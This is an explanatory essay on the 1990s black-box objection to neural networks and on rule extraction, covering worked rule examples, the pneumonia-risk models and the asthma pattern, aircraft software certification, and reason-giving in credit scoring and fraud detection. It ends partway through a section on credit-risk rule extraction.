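# The black-box objection to neural networks and the extraction of rules from them in the 1990s

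## What a trained network stores and what an extracted rule is

An artificial neural network is a program that computes its output by passing numbers through many small connected units. Its behavior depends on the strengths of the connections, which a training procedure sets from examples, so nobody writes down how the program should reach its answer. By the mid-1990s researchers had trained networks to steer a vehicle, find genes in DNA sequences and suggest diagnoses. Critics objected that a trained network was a black box, a system whose outputs people can observe but whose reasons they cannot read from its parts. People who built networks largely accepted the description. Thrun acknowledged in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* that networks had often been criticized as hard to understand, despite their practical success. Baron (1994),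 in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, listed the inability to explain a decision among their main drawbacks in real applications.

One reply to the objection was rule extraction, which takes a trained network and produces a readable description that closely matches its behaviour. The description might be a list of if-then rules or a decision tree, which classifies a case by a sequence of tests leading to a labelled leaf. How well this answers the objection depends partly on what a trained network stores and partly on what makes a rule true of it.

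### Units, weights and training

Most of the networks in this dispute were feedforward networks, in which numbers pass layer by layer from input units to output units. The input units hold the features of a case, such as a patient's age or the presence of a symptom, and the output units hold the network's classification. Hidden units sit between them, and each combines several inputs into a new quantity that later units can use. Without hidden units, a network can only separate classes with a straight boundary (a flat one when there are many inputs), and many problems need a curved or bent one.

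Each hidden or output unit does two pieces of arithmetic. It multiplies every incoming activation by the weight on that connection, adds the products, and adds a constant of its own called the bias:

s = w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + b

The unit then turns the sum into an activation, very often with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives an activation of 0.5, a sum of 5 gives about 0.99 and a sum of −3 gives about 0.05. The function acts like an on-off switch with a smooth transition, which matters because training uses its slope to adjust the weights.

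The usual training method was backpropagation. It runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and computes how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Hidden units have no target values, so the method calculates each one's share of the error by passing the errors of the units it feeds back through the connecting weights. Repeating this over many examples reduces a measure of wrong answers, sometimes with a penalty for complexity added. Nothing in the procedure pushes a hidden unit toward a meaning that a doctor or an engineer would recognise.

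### Why the weights are hard to read

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gave several reasons why a reader learns little from inspecting a trained network's weights. The first is their number. A single weight is easy enough to understand, but a typical network of the time had hundreds or thousands of them. Even a modest network with 30 inputs, 10 hidden units and a single output has 310 weights and 11 biases.

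The second difficulty, which would remain even if the numbers were few, is that hidden units can make the size and even the direction of one input's effect depend on the values of the others. Suppose a network's output should be on only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Switching on the first input then raises the output if the second is off and lowers it if the second is on, so the first input has no fixed effect of its own. A network with thirty inputs may contain many such dependencies.

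Trained networks often develop distributed representations, in which one concept is spread over many hidden units and each unit takes part in many concepts. A feature that matters in the problem domain then corresponds to a pattern of activation across the hidden layer, so examining the units one at a time will not reveal it.

Some hidden units did turn out to be interpretable, though. Baron describes a network that Rumelhart and colleagues, the developers of backpropagation, trained on the relationships in two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. Given a person and a relation, the network had to produce the related person. The weights from the people to the first hidden layer showed that one unit encoded nationality, because people in corresponding places in the two trees had opposite weights to it. Another unit encoded generation, and a third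 the branch of the family. Bochereau and Bourgine also interpreted a network that chose the opening call for a hand of bridge. Four of its hidden units had each specialised in one suit, the input to another depended on the points in the hand, and the two researchers derived bidding rules from the weights. Baron objected that each of these studies was specific to its domain. They showed that a patient person who knew the subject could sometimes decode a network, but they did not provide a method that would work on other networks.

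### What the expert systems could do

The critics were comparing neural networks with rule-based expert systems, the best-known product of artificial intelligence in the 1970s and 1980s, which stored their knowledge as explicit if-then rules supplied by human specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on treating bacterial infections, had about 200 such rules. One reads roughly: if the infection is primary bacteremia, the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gastrointestinal tract, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7 on a scale that runs up to 1) that the organism is bacteroides.

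Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, required that MYCIN not be a "black box", and gave this as perhaps the main reason for choosing symbolic reasoning over a purely statistical method. A physician could interrupt a consultation by typing WHY, and the program would display the rule it was pursuing, the conditions it had already established and the one it still needed. A second WHY showed the higher-level purpose that rule served. HOW listed the rules behind a conclusion. After the consultation, the physician could also ask why the program had not considered streptococcus, and it would show the rule that might have led to that conclusion and the condition that had failed. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, expected such abilities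 to make both experts and people seeking advice more willing to accept a program.

The if-then format did not guarantee understanding, even in the system that later critics contrasted with neural networks. Davis and colleagues said their whole approach assumed that displaying a rule is a reasonable explanation of what the system did. They said they could not formally prove this, but thought it plausible because the rules had come from experts trying to write down their own reasoning. They also found that a rule with more than about six conditions became unwieldy, and that the intent of a few rules was unclear to a newcomer even in English translation.

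With MYCIN, a physician could at least be sure that the rule on the screen was the one the program had used, because it was a translation of the code that had just been executed. A network executes sums and squashing functions. Any rules that somebody writes down for it are made afterwards and are separate from that computation, so it is always fair to ask how well they match it.

### When a rule is true of a network

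Craven defined the rule-extraction task with this in mind. Given a trained network and the data that trained it, the task is to produce a description that people can comprehend and that closely approximates the network's predictions. (Why not learn rules from the data directly and skip the network? Craven's answer was that on some problems networks predict new cases better than the common rule and tree learners do, and on those problems the network is the thing worth understanding.)

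A rule here is a statement of the conditions under which the network gives a certain answer. This requires a convention for turning graded activations into answers, such as "yes" when the output exceeds 0.5, or the class whose output unit is most active. With such a convention, if every input has finitely many possible values, some finite set of if-then rules describes the network exactly, but the number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

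Craven's example, which can be checked by hand, is a single output unit with no hidden layer and five inputs, each either on (1) or off (0). The weights on x1 to x5 are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9. The unit outputs "yes" when the bias plus the weights of the inputs that are on exceeds 0. (A logistic function with a cut-off of 0.5 would give the same answers, since it passes 0.5 exactly where the sum passes 0.) Craven extracts three conjunctive rules, whose conditions must all hold. A rule is valid if the unit outputs "yes" in every case the rule covers, whatever the values of the other inputs. One can test a rule by setting the inputs it names, giving the others the values that make the sum lowest, and checking that the sum still exceeds 0.

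| Rule for "yes" | Sum from the named inputs | Least favourable free inputs | Lowest total after the bias of −9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 and x3 | 6 + 4 + 4 = 14 | x5 on: −4 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 and not x5 | 6 + 4 = 10 | x3 off: 0 | 1 |
| x1 and x3 and not x5 | 6 + 4 = 10 | x2 off: 0 | 1 |

All three totals stay above 0, so all three rules are valid. For the second rule, Craven bounds the contribution of the free inputs, x3 and x4, between 0 and 6. The upper bound should be 4, since the weights are 4 and 0, but the error doesn't affect the rule's validity, which depends only on the lower bound.

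The rule "x1 and x2 and x3 and x4" is also valid, but it is worse because the condition on x4 is unnecessary. Craven therefore asks for rules that are maximally general, meaning that removing any condition would make them invalid. The rule "x1 and x2 and not x5" meets this requirement. Without "not x5", the total can fall to 6 + 4 − 4 − 9 = −3. Without x2 it can fall to 6 − 9 = −3, and without x1 to 4 − 9 = −5. The other two rules are also maximally general.

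Three rules for one unit is already a little clumsy, and they overlap in a way that suggests a shorter statement. Each contains x1, and each adds two of the same three conditions: x2, x3, not x5. So they collapse into one:

**"Yes" if x1 is on and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5} hold.**

The second half is an m-of-n condition, which holds when at least m of its n listed conditions hold; a rule built on one is an m-of-n rule. The collapsed rule matches the unit on all 32 possible inputs, 8 of which get a "yes". If k is the number of conditions in the braces that hold, the unit's total is 6·x1 + 4k − 13. With x1 on, the total is −3 when k is 1 and +1 when k is 2, so at least two conditions must hold. With x1 off, the total is only −1 even when k is 3.

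This form suits networks because a unit works in a similar way, adding up evidence and comparing the total with a threshold. Conjunctive rules can express the same condition, but they need a separate rule for each combination, so 2 of 3 takes three rules and 5 of 10 takes 252.

### Three measures and a sorting of methods

Real networks rarely allow such a tidy result, and the extracted description is usually an approximation. Researchers often judge it by its accuracy, fidelity and comprehensibility. Accuracy is the share of new cases that a model classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the extracted description gives the same answer as the network, including cases where the network is wrong. Comprehensibility is how well people can understand the description, which researchers in the 1990s usually estimated from its size.

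The five-input unit shows how the last two can conflict. The shorter rule "yes if x1 and x2" has two conditions instead of four, but it differs from the unit on 4 of the 32 inputs. It gives "yes" on two where the unit gives "no", and "no" on two where the unit gives "yes". If all inputs are equally common, its fidelity is 87.5%. Whether the shorter rule is preferable depends on what the reader wants it for.

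By the mid-1990s there were enough extraction methods to need classifying. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed the scheme that most later writers adopted. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *The truth will come to light*, explained that it was meant to allow systematic comparison. Its best-known division is based on how much a method uses the network's interior.

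A decompositional method extracts rules for each unit from its weights and then combines them. The additions above do this for a single unit. For a network with a hidden layer, the extracted rules might be that the output is on when any of three hidden units is on, that the first hidden unit is on when x1 and x2 are, that the second is on when x2, x3 and x4 are, and that the third is on when x5 is. Substituting the hidden units' rules into the output's rule gives a rule in terms of the inputs, "yes if x1 and x2, or x2 and x3 and x4, or x5". Craven calls this the local approach. It assumes that each hidden unit behaves more or less like a switch.

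A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and learns rules from its outputs for chosen inputs. For the five-input unit, it would try some or all of the 32 possible inputs, record the outputs, and look for rules that reproduce them. An eclectic method uses knowledge of the network's internals to guide that learning. For example, because the weight on x4 is 0, it could hold x4 fixed and cover every case with 16 inputs.

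## The case against opaque networks in medicine and safety engineering

Medical interest in neural networks grew quickly in the 1990s. Dybowski, in *Neural Computation in Medicine*, reported that the Medline database had 2 articles about them for 1990 and 473 for 1998. Complaints about their opacity grew too. Corbett-Clark's *Explanation from Neural Networks* (1998), an Oxford engineering thesis partly funded by Rolls-Royce, called lack of transparency a frequent criticism. It cited half a dozen works on the point, including 1995 articles in *The Lancet* by Wyatt and by Baxt. Corbett-Clark thought unexplained classifications might be unsatisfactory in aircraft, power stations and medicine, and in lending, where an applicant may have a legal right to reasons.

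"Unsatisfactory" covers several complaints here, and an answer to one of them may leave the others standing.

One argument is about trust. A doctor who cannot understand a program's advice may ignore it, however accurate it is. For much the same reason, Scott and colleagues had expected MYCIN's explanations to make people more willing to accept the program. This is a claim about users, so evidence that doctors do accept unexplained advice would answer it. It also has little to do with whether the advice is good, since a plausible explanation can win trust for a bad model.

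A more serious complaint is that nobody can find a network's mistakes by reading it, which would matter even if every doctor were happy to take its advice. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used a network themselves in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, but they listed this as a weakness. They wrote that it is difficult to inspect a trained network to see what it has learned, or to modify it to include medical knowledge that the training data lack.

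Responsibility for a neural network's errors is also harder to assign. If MYCIN gave bad advice, somebody could find the rule behind it and the specialist who had supplied that rule. Nobody chooses a network's individual weights, which are set by training. One group collects the data, another picks the number of hidden units and decides when to stop training, and a doctor acts on the output, so each can plausibly say the fault lies elsewhere. An explanation of the output would help show what went wrong, but it would not settle who should have noticed.

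Engineers also complained about the difficulty of tracing a network's behaviour to a specification, which this section discusses below. The pneumonia project that Cooper and colleagues reported on is the best practical example of the complaint about hidden mistakes.

### The pneumonia models

A mid-1990s project aimed to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. Hospital care cost many times more, and most patients recovered, so a model that could identify low-risk patients would save a lot of money.

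Cooper and colleagues used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals with pneumonia in 1987 and 1988. Each record held 46 findings, such as age, breathing rate, blood test results and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients died. The researchers built eight models from 9,847 of the cases and tested them on the other 4,352. The neural network had 63 inputs (some findings appeared in two forms), eight hidden units and about 600 weights. The other models included a rule learner, a nearest-neighbour method and logistic regression, which passes a single weighted sum of the findings through the logistic function and so amounts to a network without hidden units.

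To score each model, the researchers had it pick out the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many had died. When the models picked the safest tenth of the test patients, about 435 people, no more than two had died, though one model could not pick so small a group. The researchers repeated this for larger groups, up to the safest 60%, and the models' error rates never differed by more than one percentage point. The neural network, logistic regression and a tree-like mixture of regressions did best. But the differences were so small that the researchers calculated it would take between 27,419 and about 2.6 million test cases to reliably separate logistic regression from one of the other models.

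The network did better on a second set of records. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) compared 11 models on 2,287 patients from five institutions, some treated in hospital and some at home. The models predicted deaths, severe complications and certain admissions to intensive care. The best was a network trained with two new techniques. The first trained it to rank patients by risk, whereas ordinary training would have pushed its output towards 0 for patients who did well and 1 for those who did badly. The second, multitask learning, trained it to predict related outcomes at the same time, such as length of stay, because a long stay suggests a patient was in danger even if they had none of the dire outcomes.

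Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, compared the project's multitask networks with logistic regression by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On one dataset, presumably the smaller one, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the 14,199 patients, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

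### The asthma rule

Despite these scores, the project did not go on to use the network on patients. Caruana had worked on the networks, and he and his colleagues described this two decades later.

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) presented the project's rule learner in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. It could treat a missed death as a more serious mistake than an unnecessary admission. On one of the pneumonia datasets, it learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true of the patients in the records, but it was backwards as medical advice because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals knew of the danger and often sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) added that asthmatics also tend to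 seek care sooner.

The records therefore showed what happened to asthmatics who received intensive care, while the doctor needed to know what would happen to them without it. Cooper and colleagues recognized this general problem in their data in 1997. Because all their patients had been in hospital, they had to assume that anyone with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. That assumption fails for asthmatics, so using a model that had learned the pattern to help decide admissions could lead doctors to send home the patients who most needed a bed.

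The team reasoned that if the rule learner had found the pattern, the network had surely found it too. They could have dealt with asthma, and Caruana and colleagues mention retraining the network without asthmatics, removing asthma from the inputs, or relabelling the asthmatics in the training data as deaths. But the team worried about the patterns they did not know about. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective, and nobody would have found out by looking at 600 weights. So they went forward only with models they could read, such as logistic regression. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single negative weight, which somebody could set to zero or make positive.

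### What the case does and does not establish

The asthma story shows that a model can predict accurately and still give dangerous advice, though people tend to take more from it than it supports. The 1997 paper does not report the asthma pattern, but we don't have to rely on anyone's memory for it, because Caruana and colleagues found it again when they reanalyzed the 14,199 patients with a newer kind of readable model.

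But it was a rule learner, trained separately on the records, that exposed the fault. Strictly speaking, the rule revealed a problem with the data, and the team inferred that the network shared it. The inference was reasonable. They could also have checked it without understanding a single weight, by giving the network the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. The same test would work for pregnancy if the records included it. The trouble is that somebody has to think of asthma or pregnancy first, whereas a person reading through a list of rules can be surprised by one. (Even that takes some patience. The rule sets in the 1997 comparison had between 90 and 427 rules, and 204 on average.)

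The later analysis shows why it would have been risky to compromise by using the network for predictions and a separate readable model to look for problems in the data. The newer model adds up a separate curve for each finding, plus a few terms for pairs of findings, and a doctor can look at each one as a graph. Besides the asthma pattern, the graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive treatment. Nobody in the original project had recognised these patterns. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* says that the network of the 1990s had probably learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, and that nobody knew because the rule learner had produced no rules about them.

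I think this supports both sides. The team was right to fear that the network contained other dangerous patterns. But the readable models they had at the time did not reveal those patterns, so readability was less of a safeguard than the asthma story suggests.

The case also does not show that people must always give up accuracy to get a readable model. On the larger dataset, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843 and the newer readable model had 0.858. A network that beat logistic regression by 0.02 on that dataset would have had about the same AUC as the readable model.

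### Software certification and trained weights

In safety engineering the objection takes a different form, because engineers usually have to show in advance that a system will do what it should. In the 1990s the main standard for aircraft software was DO-178B, published in 1992. Roughly, it requires developers to turn what the system must do into increasingly detailed requirements, and then into code. They must be able to trace every requirement to the code that meets it, and every piece of code to a requirement that justifies it. They base their tests on the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise.

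Suppose a developer wants to certify a network that decides whether an aircraft engine is faulty, one of Corbett-Clark's examples of a classification problem. The code is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies the logistic function. It is easy to trace to a requirement such as "compute the weighted sum", and since it has hardly any branches, one test input will exercise nearly all of it. So the developer could satisfy much of the standard while learning almost nothing about whether the network can recognise a faulty engine. That depends on the weights, and no requirement specifies that the weight from input 12 to hidden unit 4 should be 0.37. The standard expects detailed requirements between the general requirement to detect faults and the network's several hundred weights, but the developer has only a set of examples and a training procedure.

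The training examples are not a sufficient specification, because they define the correct output only for those cases, and the developer also needs to know what the network will do in cases between and beyond them. Corbett-Clark points out that the boundary a network draws between classes is meaningless in regions unlike its training data. Unless somebody adds a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, the network will classify inputs from those regions just as it does any others.

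Extracted rules might solve this problem, since an engineer could compare them with the requirements one at a time. This would only work if the rules matched the network, or if the engineer knew where they differed. Corbett-Clark listed a lack of equivalence between network and explanation among the common faults of the methods then available. A doctor who wants a rough idea of what a network has learned may be able to accept a few mismatches, but when an engineer is certifying an aircraft, a mismatch could hide the behavior that causes a crash.

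### The argument that testing is enough

Some people thought the demand for explainable networks was misplaced, because medicine already relies on many things that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin because patients got better, for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it reduces inflammation. Hospitals judge a radiologist by her training and record, and do not require her to write down the rules by which she recognises a tumour, which she probably couldn't do. If tested performance is good enough for drugs and human experts, they argued, neural networks should not have to meet a higher standard.

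People still make this argument. An interviewee in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* (2019) called the black-box problem a myth, partly because clinicians depend on magnetic resonance imaging without really understanding how it works. This example is weaker than that of aspirin, because physicists and engineers understand the scanner and can work out when its images will be misleading. The people who built a trained network may understand it no better than the people who use it.

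Refusing to use a network can also harm patients. Cooper and colleagues argued in 2005 that for a disease as common and expensive as pneumonia, even small improvements in prediction would probably bring significant gains in the quality and efficiency of care. If the network does rank patients better, some will come to harm because their doctor used the readable model, and nobody will be able to identify them.

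In 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration approved PAPNET, which used a neural network to look for abnormal cells on cervical smears. The approved use was narrow. After laboratory staff had examined a smear and found it normal, PAPNET picked out images of the most suspicious-looking cells, and a person reviewed them and decided. The approval is good evidence that a regulator would accept an unexplained network, but only in a job where the lack of explanation hardly mattered, because a trained person can see whether a cell is abnormal without knowing why the network picked it. That kind of check isn't possible for a prediction that a patient will survive at home.

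Testing can also find faults that would be hard to find by reading the model. *Predicting mortality after coronary artery bypass surgery* describes a network trained on 4,782 patients who had heart surgery in Ontario in 1991. It did poorly when researchers tested it on more than 10,000 patients from the next two years, and so did a regression model that included every possible interaction between the inputs. This suggests that both had fitted chance patterns in the 1991 data.

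### How far testing reaches

Testing is a less practical way to establish a network's safety when failures are rare, because it requires so many cases. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each case, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5%, which takes about 3/p cases without a failure when p is small. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 at that confidence level therefore takes about 300 cases, and ruling out 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

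Aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is about one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Ordinary software can't be tested for that long either, which is largely why certifiers examine its requirements and code as well as test results. A neural network would need just as much testing, but it gives certifiers much less else to examine.

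Medicine can tolerate higher failure rates, so testing is more informative there, at least for patients as a whole. Two deaths among the 435 safest pneumonia patients is a rate of about 0.5%, and that result would not be surprising even if the true rate were about 1.4%. Testing is much less informative for small groups of patients. If a condition affects one patient in 500, a test set of 4,352 would contain about nine people who have it. Even if all nine survived, the true death rate for patients with the condition could be as high as 28%.

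More data would solve that problem, but it would not correct the error about asthma. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and received the same care, so the asthmatics among them also did well. A network that rates asthmatics as low-risk therefore scores better on the test, and more records of the same kind would only make the error look better established. The person who objected to the asthma rule knew something about asthma that was not in the records.

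The comparison with drugs is less favourable to networks when it comes to testing. Drug regulators rely on trials in which some patients take the drug, and they would not approve a drug on the strength of old hospital records. The equivalent for a network is a trial in which its advice affects how patients are treated. Cooper and colleagues proposed something close to this in 1997. They said that randomly sending pneumonia patients home would be unethical, but that a trial could randomly give some doctors access to the model and compare how their patients fared. They considered high accuracy on past cases probably necessary for a useful decision aid, but not enough to show that it would improve care.

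## The duty to give reasons in credit scoring

American lenders had less freedom than doctors to accept unexplained predictions, because the law already required them to explain their refusals when neural networks came on the market. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, race, age, marital status and several other characteristics, and Congress added a right to reasons in 1976. An applicant who knows why a lender refused her can correct a mistake in her records or work on the problem. She may also notice that the stated reason doesn't fit her case, a possible sign of discrimination.

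### What a lender had to disclose

When a lender refuses credit or worsens its terms, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives the reasons or tells the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons and to state them specifically. Even a lender that uses a computer model may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

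The Federal Reserve, which was in charge of the regulation in the 1990s, published an official commentary on it. Lenders had a strong incentive to follow the commentary because, according to its introduction, doing so in good faith protected them from civil liability. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over the regulation in 2011, and the commentary's section on notices is now the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*.

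Under the commentary, a lender does not have to reveal its formula or explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. No set number of reasons is required, though the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. But the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. If the age of the applicant's car was a main reason for the refusal, the notice must include it, even if its connection to repaying a loan is unclear.

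So a lender could legally use a model that nobody could read. The applicant would receive perhaps four short phrases whether or not the model was readable, and the lender's difficulty was working out which four to give.

### Reasons from a scorecard

Most lenders that used statistics at the time used a scorecard, which awards points for each attribute of an applicant and adds them up. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to derive reasons from a scorecard. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants whose totals were at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. Either way, the reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

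Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 180:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants | Shortfall against those who barely passed | Shortfall against all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 70 | 75 | 20 | 25 |
| Years at address | 15 | 30 | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Card balances | 35 | 45 | 55 | 10 | 20 |
| Years in job | 40 | 40 | 45 | 0 | 5 |
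| Total | 140 | 185 | 220 | 45 | 80 |

The two methods give different main reasons. The main reason is payment history if the lender compares the applicant with people who barely passed, but years at address if it compares her with everybody. The commentary allows either method, and any other that gives substantially similar results.

This disagreement is fairly harmless, because it only concerns whom to compare the applicant with. Once the lender has chosen a comparison, the applicant's shortfalls on the individual items add up exactly to the difference between the two total scores. If she had earned 30 points instead of 15 for her years at her address, her total would have been 15 points higher, whatever else was on her application.

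### Why interactions break the method

Because hidden units can make one factor's effect depend on the others, a network has no separate points to compare.

Suppose a network gives an applicant a score of 100 if she has neither a recent missed payment nor a nearly full credit card, 60 if she has one of them, and 55 if she has both. The lender approves anybody who scores at least 70, so it refuses an applicant who has both. To find its reasons, the lender might remove one attribute at a time and score her again. Removing either one would raise her score by only 5 points, to 60, and the lender would still refuse her. By this test, neither attribute had much to do with the refusal.

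The lender could instead start from an applicant with a clean record. Adding either the missed payment or the nearly full card takes 40 points off her score and turns an approval into a refusal. Since either attribute alone is enough for a refusal, removing only one of them helps little.

The choice of baseline can also reverse the ranking of reasons. Suppose the applicant has lived at her address for only a short time, which always lowers a score by 10 points. Her score is now 45.

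| Attribute | Points gained by removing it from this applicant | Points lost by adding it to a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 5 | 40 |
| Nearly full card | 5 | 40 |
| Short time at address | 10 | 10 |

The applicant's short time at her address is the main reason for the refusal when measured from her own record, but the least important of the three when measured from a clean record. The second ranking is more useful to her here because she would score 90 and get the loan if she fixed the other two problems, but would score 60 if she waited a few years at the same address and fixed only one of them.

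A lender could compromise by averaging each attribute's effect over the different orders in which the attributes might be added. SHAP, a popular later method, is based on this principle. The average would assign 22.5 points each to the missed payment and the card, and 10 to the address. These figures add up to the total of 55 points, but no single change to this applicant's record would alter her score by 22.5 points.

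If there were only three adverse attributes, the lender could avoid the problem by listing them all, since Regulation B does not require reasons to be listed in order. With thirty inputs and room for about four reasons, however, the ranking determines which reasons the applicant sees. The commentary's two methods can't produce this ranking, because both start from the applicant's score on each factor, and a network has no such scores. The lender could try another method, but would have difficulty showing that the results were "substantially similar" to those of a calculation it could not perform.

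A network trained without interactions between inputs would avoid these problems, but a scorecard with suitable points for each range of values could do the same job, so there would be little reason to use a network.

### Networks for fraud

Card companies used neural networks in the 1990s to detect fraud. HNC, a San Diego company that FICO later acquired, introduced its Falcon system in 1992, according to FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*. By 2001, HNC's products helped screen 85% of American credit card transactions, according to CU Times' *Major vendor now bids to throw neural net over money launderers* (2001).

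Fraud-detection systems gave reasons as well. *Fraud detection using predictive modeling*, HNC's patent by Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues (1998), describes a network that uses a customer's recent transactions and spending habits to estimate the chance that a transaction is fraudulent. It can also produce reason codes, which identify the inputs that most affected the score. A fraud analyst sees the score and explanations on a screen beside the account's transactions from the past seven days and six months.

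For the reason codes, Gopinathan and colleagues preferred a technique by Levey, another HNC inventor. His *A neural network with expert system functionality* (1992) described networks as largely black boxes, called this one of the obstacles to their wider acceptance, and noted that lenders had to explain negative loan decisions. Its main example was a loan-scoring network with 13 inputs. Levey's method also produced if-then rules and could detect when the known facts settled a decision regardless of the missing ones. Craven's test for a valid rule uses the same idea. At least one vendor was therefore trying to solve the lenders' legal problem at the start of the decade.

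Speed was another difficulty. *Fast explanations of scored observations* (Titan, 1998) described an existing method that replaced each input in turn with its population average and scored the case again. A network with 100 inputs needed 100 extra scorings per case, too many for a system that handled thousands of card transactions an hour. Titan's alternative divides each input's past values into ranges beforehand and records the network's average score for the cases in each range. When a new case arrives, the program looks up the range for each input and names the input whose average score is closest to the score the network gave the case.

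This method is quick, but because it relies on average scores, it can name a reason the network did not use. Suppose fraudsters mostly buy expensive goods late at night, and the network uses only the price. Late transactions will still have high average scores because so many of them are expensive, so the program might give the hour as the reason for a high score. A fraud analyst could accept that, since the hour is a real clue to fraud. In a loan refusal, the same error would be a false statement about what the lender had scored.

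Good methods may give different reasons for the same score. FICO compared Titan's method with LIME, a later technique that fits a simple model to a network's outputs near one case. The two methods gave the same top three reasons in only 11% of a sample of high-scoring fraud cases, and shared two of the three in 53%. FICO's experts preferred the company's own method, but their preference is not independent evidence.

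The law also treated the two uses differently. *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1995), the Federal Reserve's revision of its commentary, stated that refusing to authorize a transaction at the point of sale is generally not an adverse action. A customer whose card Falcon had blocked in a shop therefore had no right under Regulation B to a list of principal reasons. The analyst, not the customer, needed an explanation, and she could check a poor one by looking at the account or phoning the customer.

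### Whether the law kept networks out of lending

Neural networks succeeded in fraud detection and struggled in lending. This may be because only lenders had to give reasons, but the two jobs also differed in how much a network could improve on existing methods.

In lending, the measured improvements from neural networks were small. *A Comparison of Neural Networks and Linear Scoring Models in the Credit Union Environment* (Desai, Crook and Overstreet, 1996) used loan records from three credit unions. Networks built for a particular credit union looked promising for identifying bad loans, but logistic regression did about as well on good and bad loans combined. *Neural Network Credit Scoring Models* (West, 2000) tested five kinds of network on two sets of real applicants and found a possible improvement in accuracy of 0.5% to 3%. The standard feedforward network was not the best of the five,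 and logistic regression was the best of the older methods tested.

For a large lender with a million applicants, a gain of half a percentage point would mean 5,000 more correct decisions. But lenders had reason to doubt that they would see the whole gain in practice. Their records showed only how accepted applicants had repaid, much as the pneumonia records showed only patients who had been in hospital. A network can fit such records closely and still be wrong about the people the lender had turned away.

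Hand and Henley (1997) reviewed the field in *Statistical Classification Methods in Consumer Credit Scoring* and concluded that no method was best overall. Banks had been experimenting with neural networks for several years without adopting them for regular use. This was partly, they argued, because networks are most useful when the structure of the data is poorly understood, and lenders had been building scorecards on similar data for decades. They also thought that users and clients much preferred methods they could easily understand to black boxes.

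Hand and Henley were writing in Britain, where no statute required lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal. If the American law requiring this had been the main obstacle to neural networks, British banks should have been noticeably keener on them, but Hand and Henley do not indicate that they were. This evidence is only suggestive, since British lenders had their own reasons to want decisions they could explain to customers.

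Regulation B did not ban networks either. *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts* (2019) quotes the Federal Reserve's position that the regulation "neither requires nor endorses any particular method of credit analysis". Lenders probably stayed with scorecards because of both the law and the small gains from switching. A lender with a scorecard could follow a method that the commentary expressly accepted. Switching to a network would have meant giving up that legal protection, and few lenders would do so for an improvement of a percentage point or two that might not last. If networks had been 20 points better, lenders would have had good reason to pay for a way to explain them.

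### Extracting rules from credit-scoring networks

Rule extraction might have let lenders keep most of a network's accuracy and still give reasons. The best-known attempt is by Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2003), in *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation*. They used three sets of real credit records: a public German set of 1,000 applicants and two sets from Benelux lenders, with about 3,100 and 7,200 applicants.

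The researchers compared three methods. Neurorule, which Setiono had helped develop, first removes as many of a trained network's connections as it can without losing much accuracy. It then sorts each hidden unit's activations into a few groups and generates rules that link the inputs to those groups and the groups to the network's output. The second method, Trepan, learns a decision tree from a network's outputs. The third, Nefclass, trains a network whose structure corresponds to fuzzy rules.

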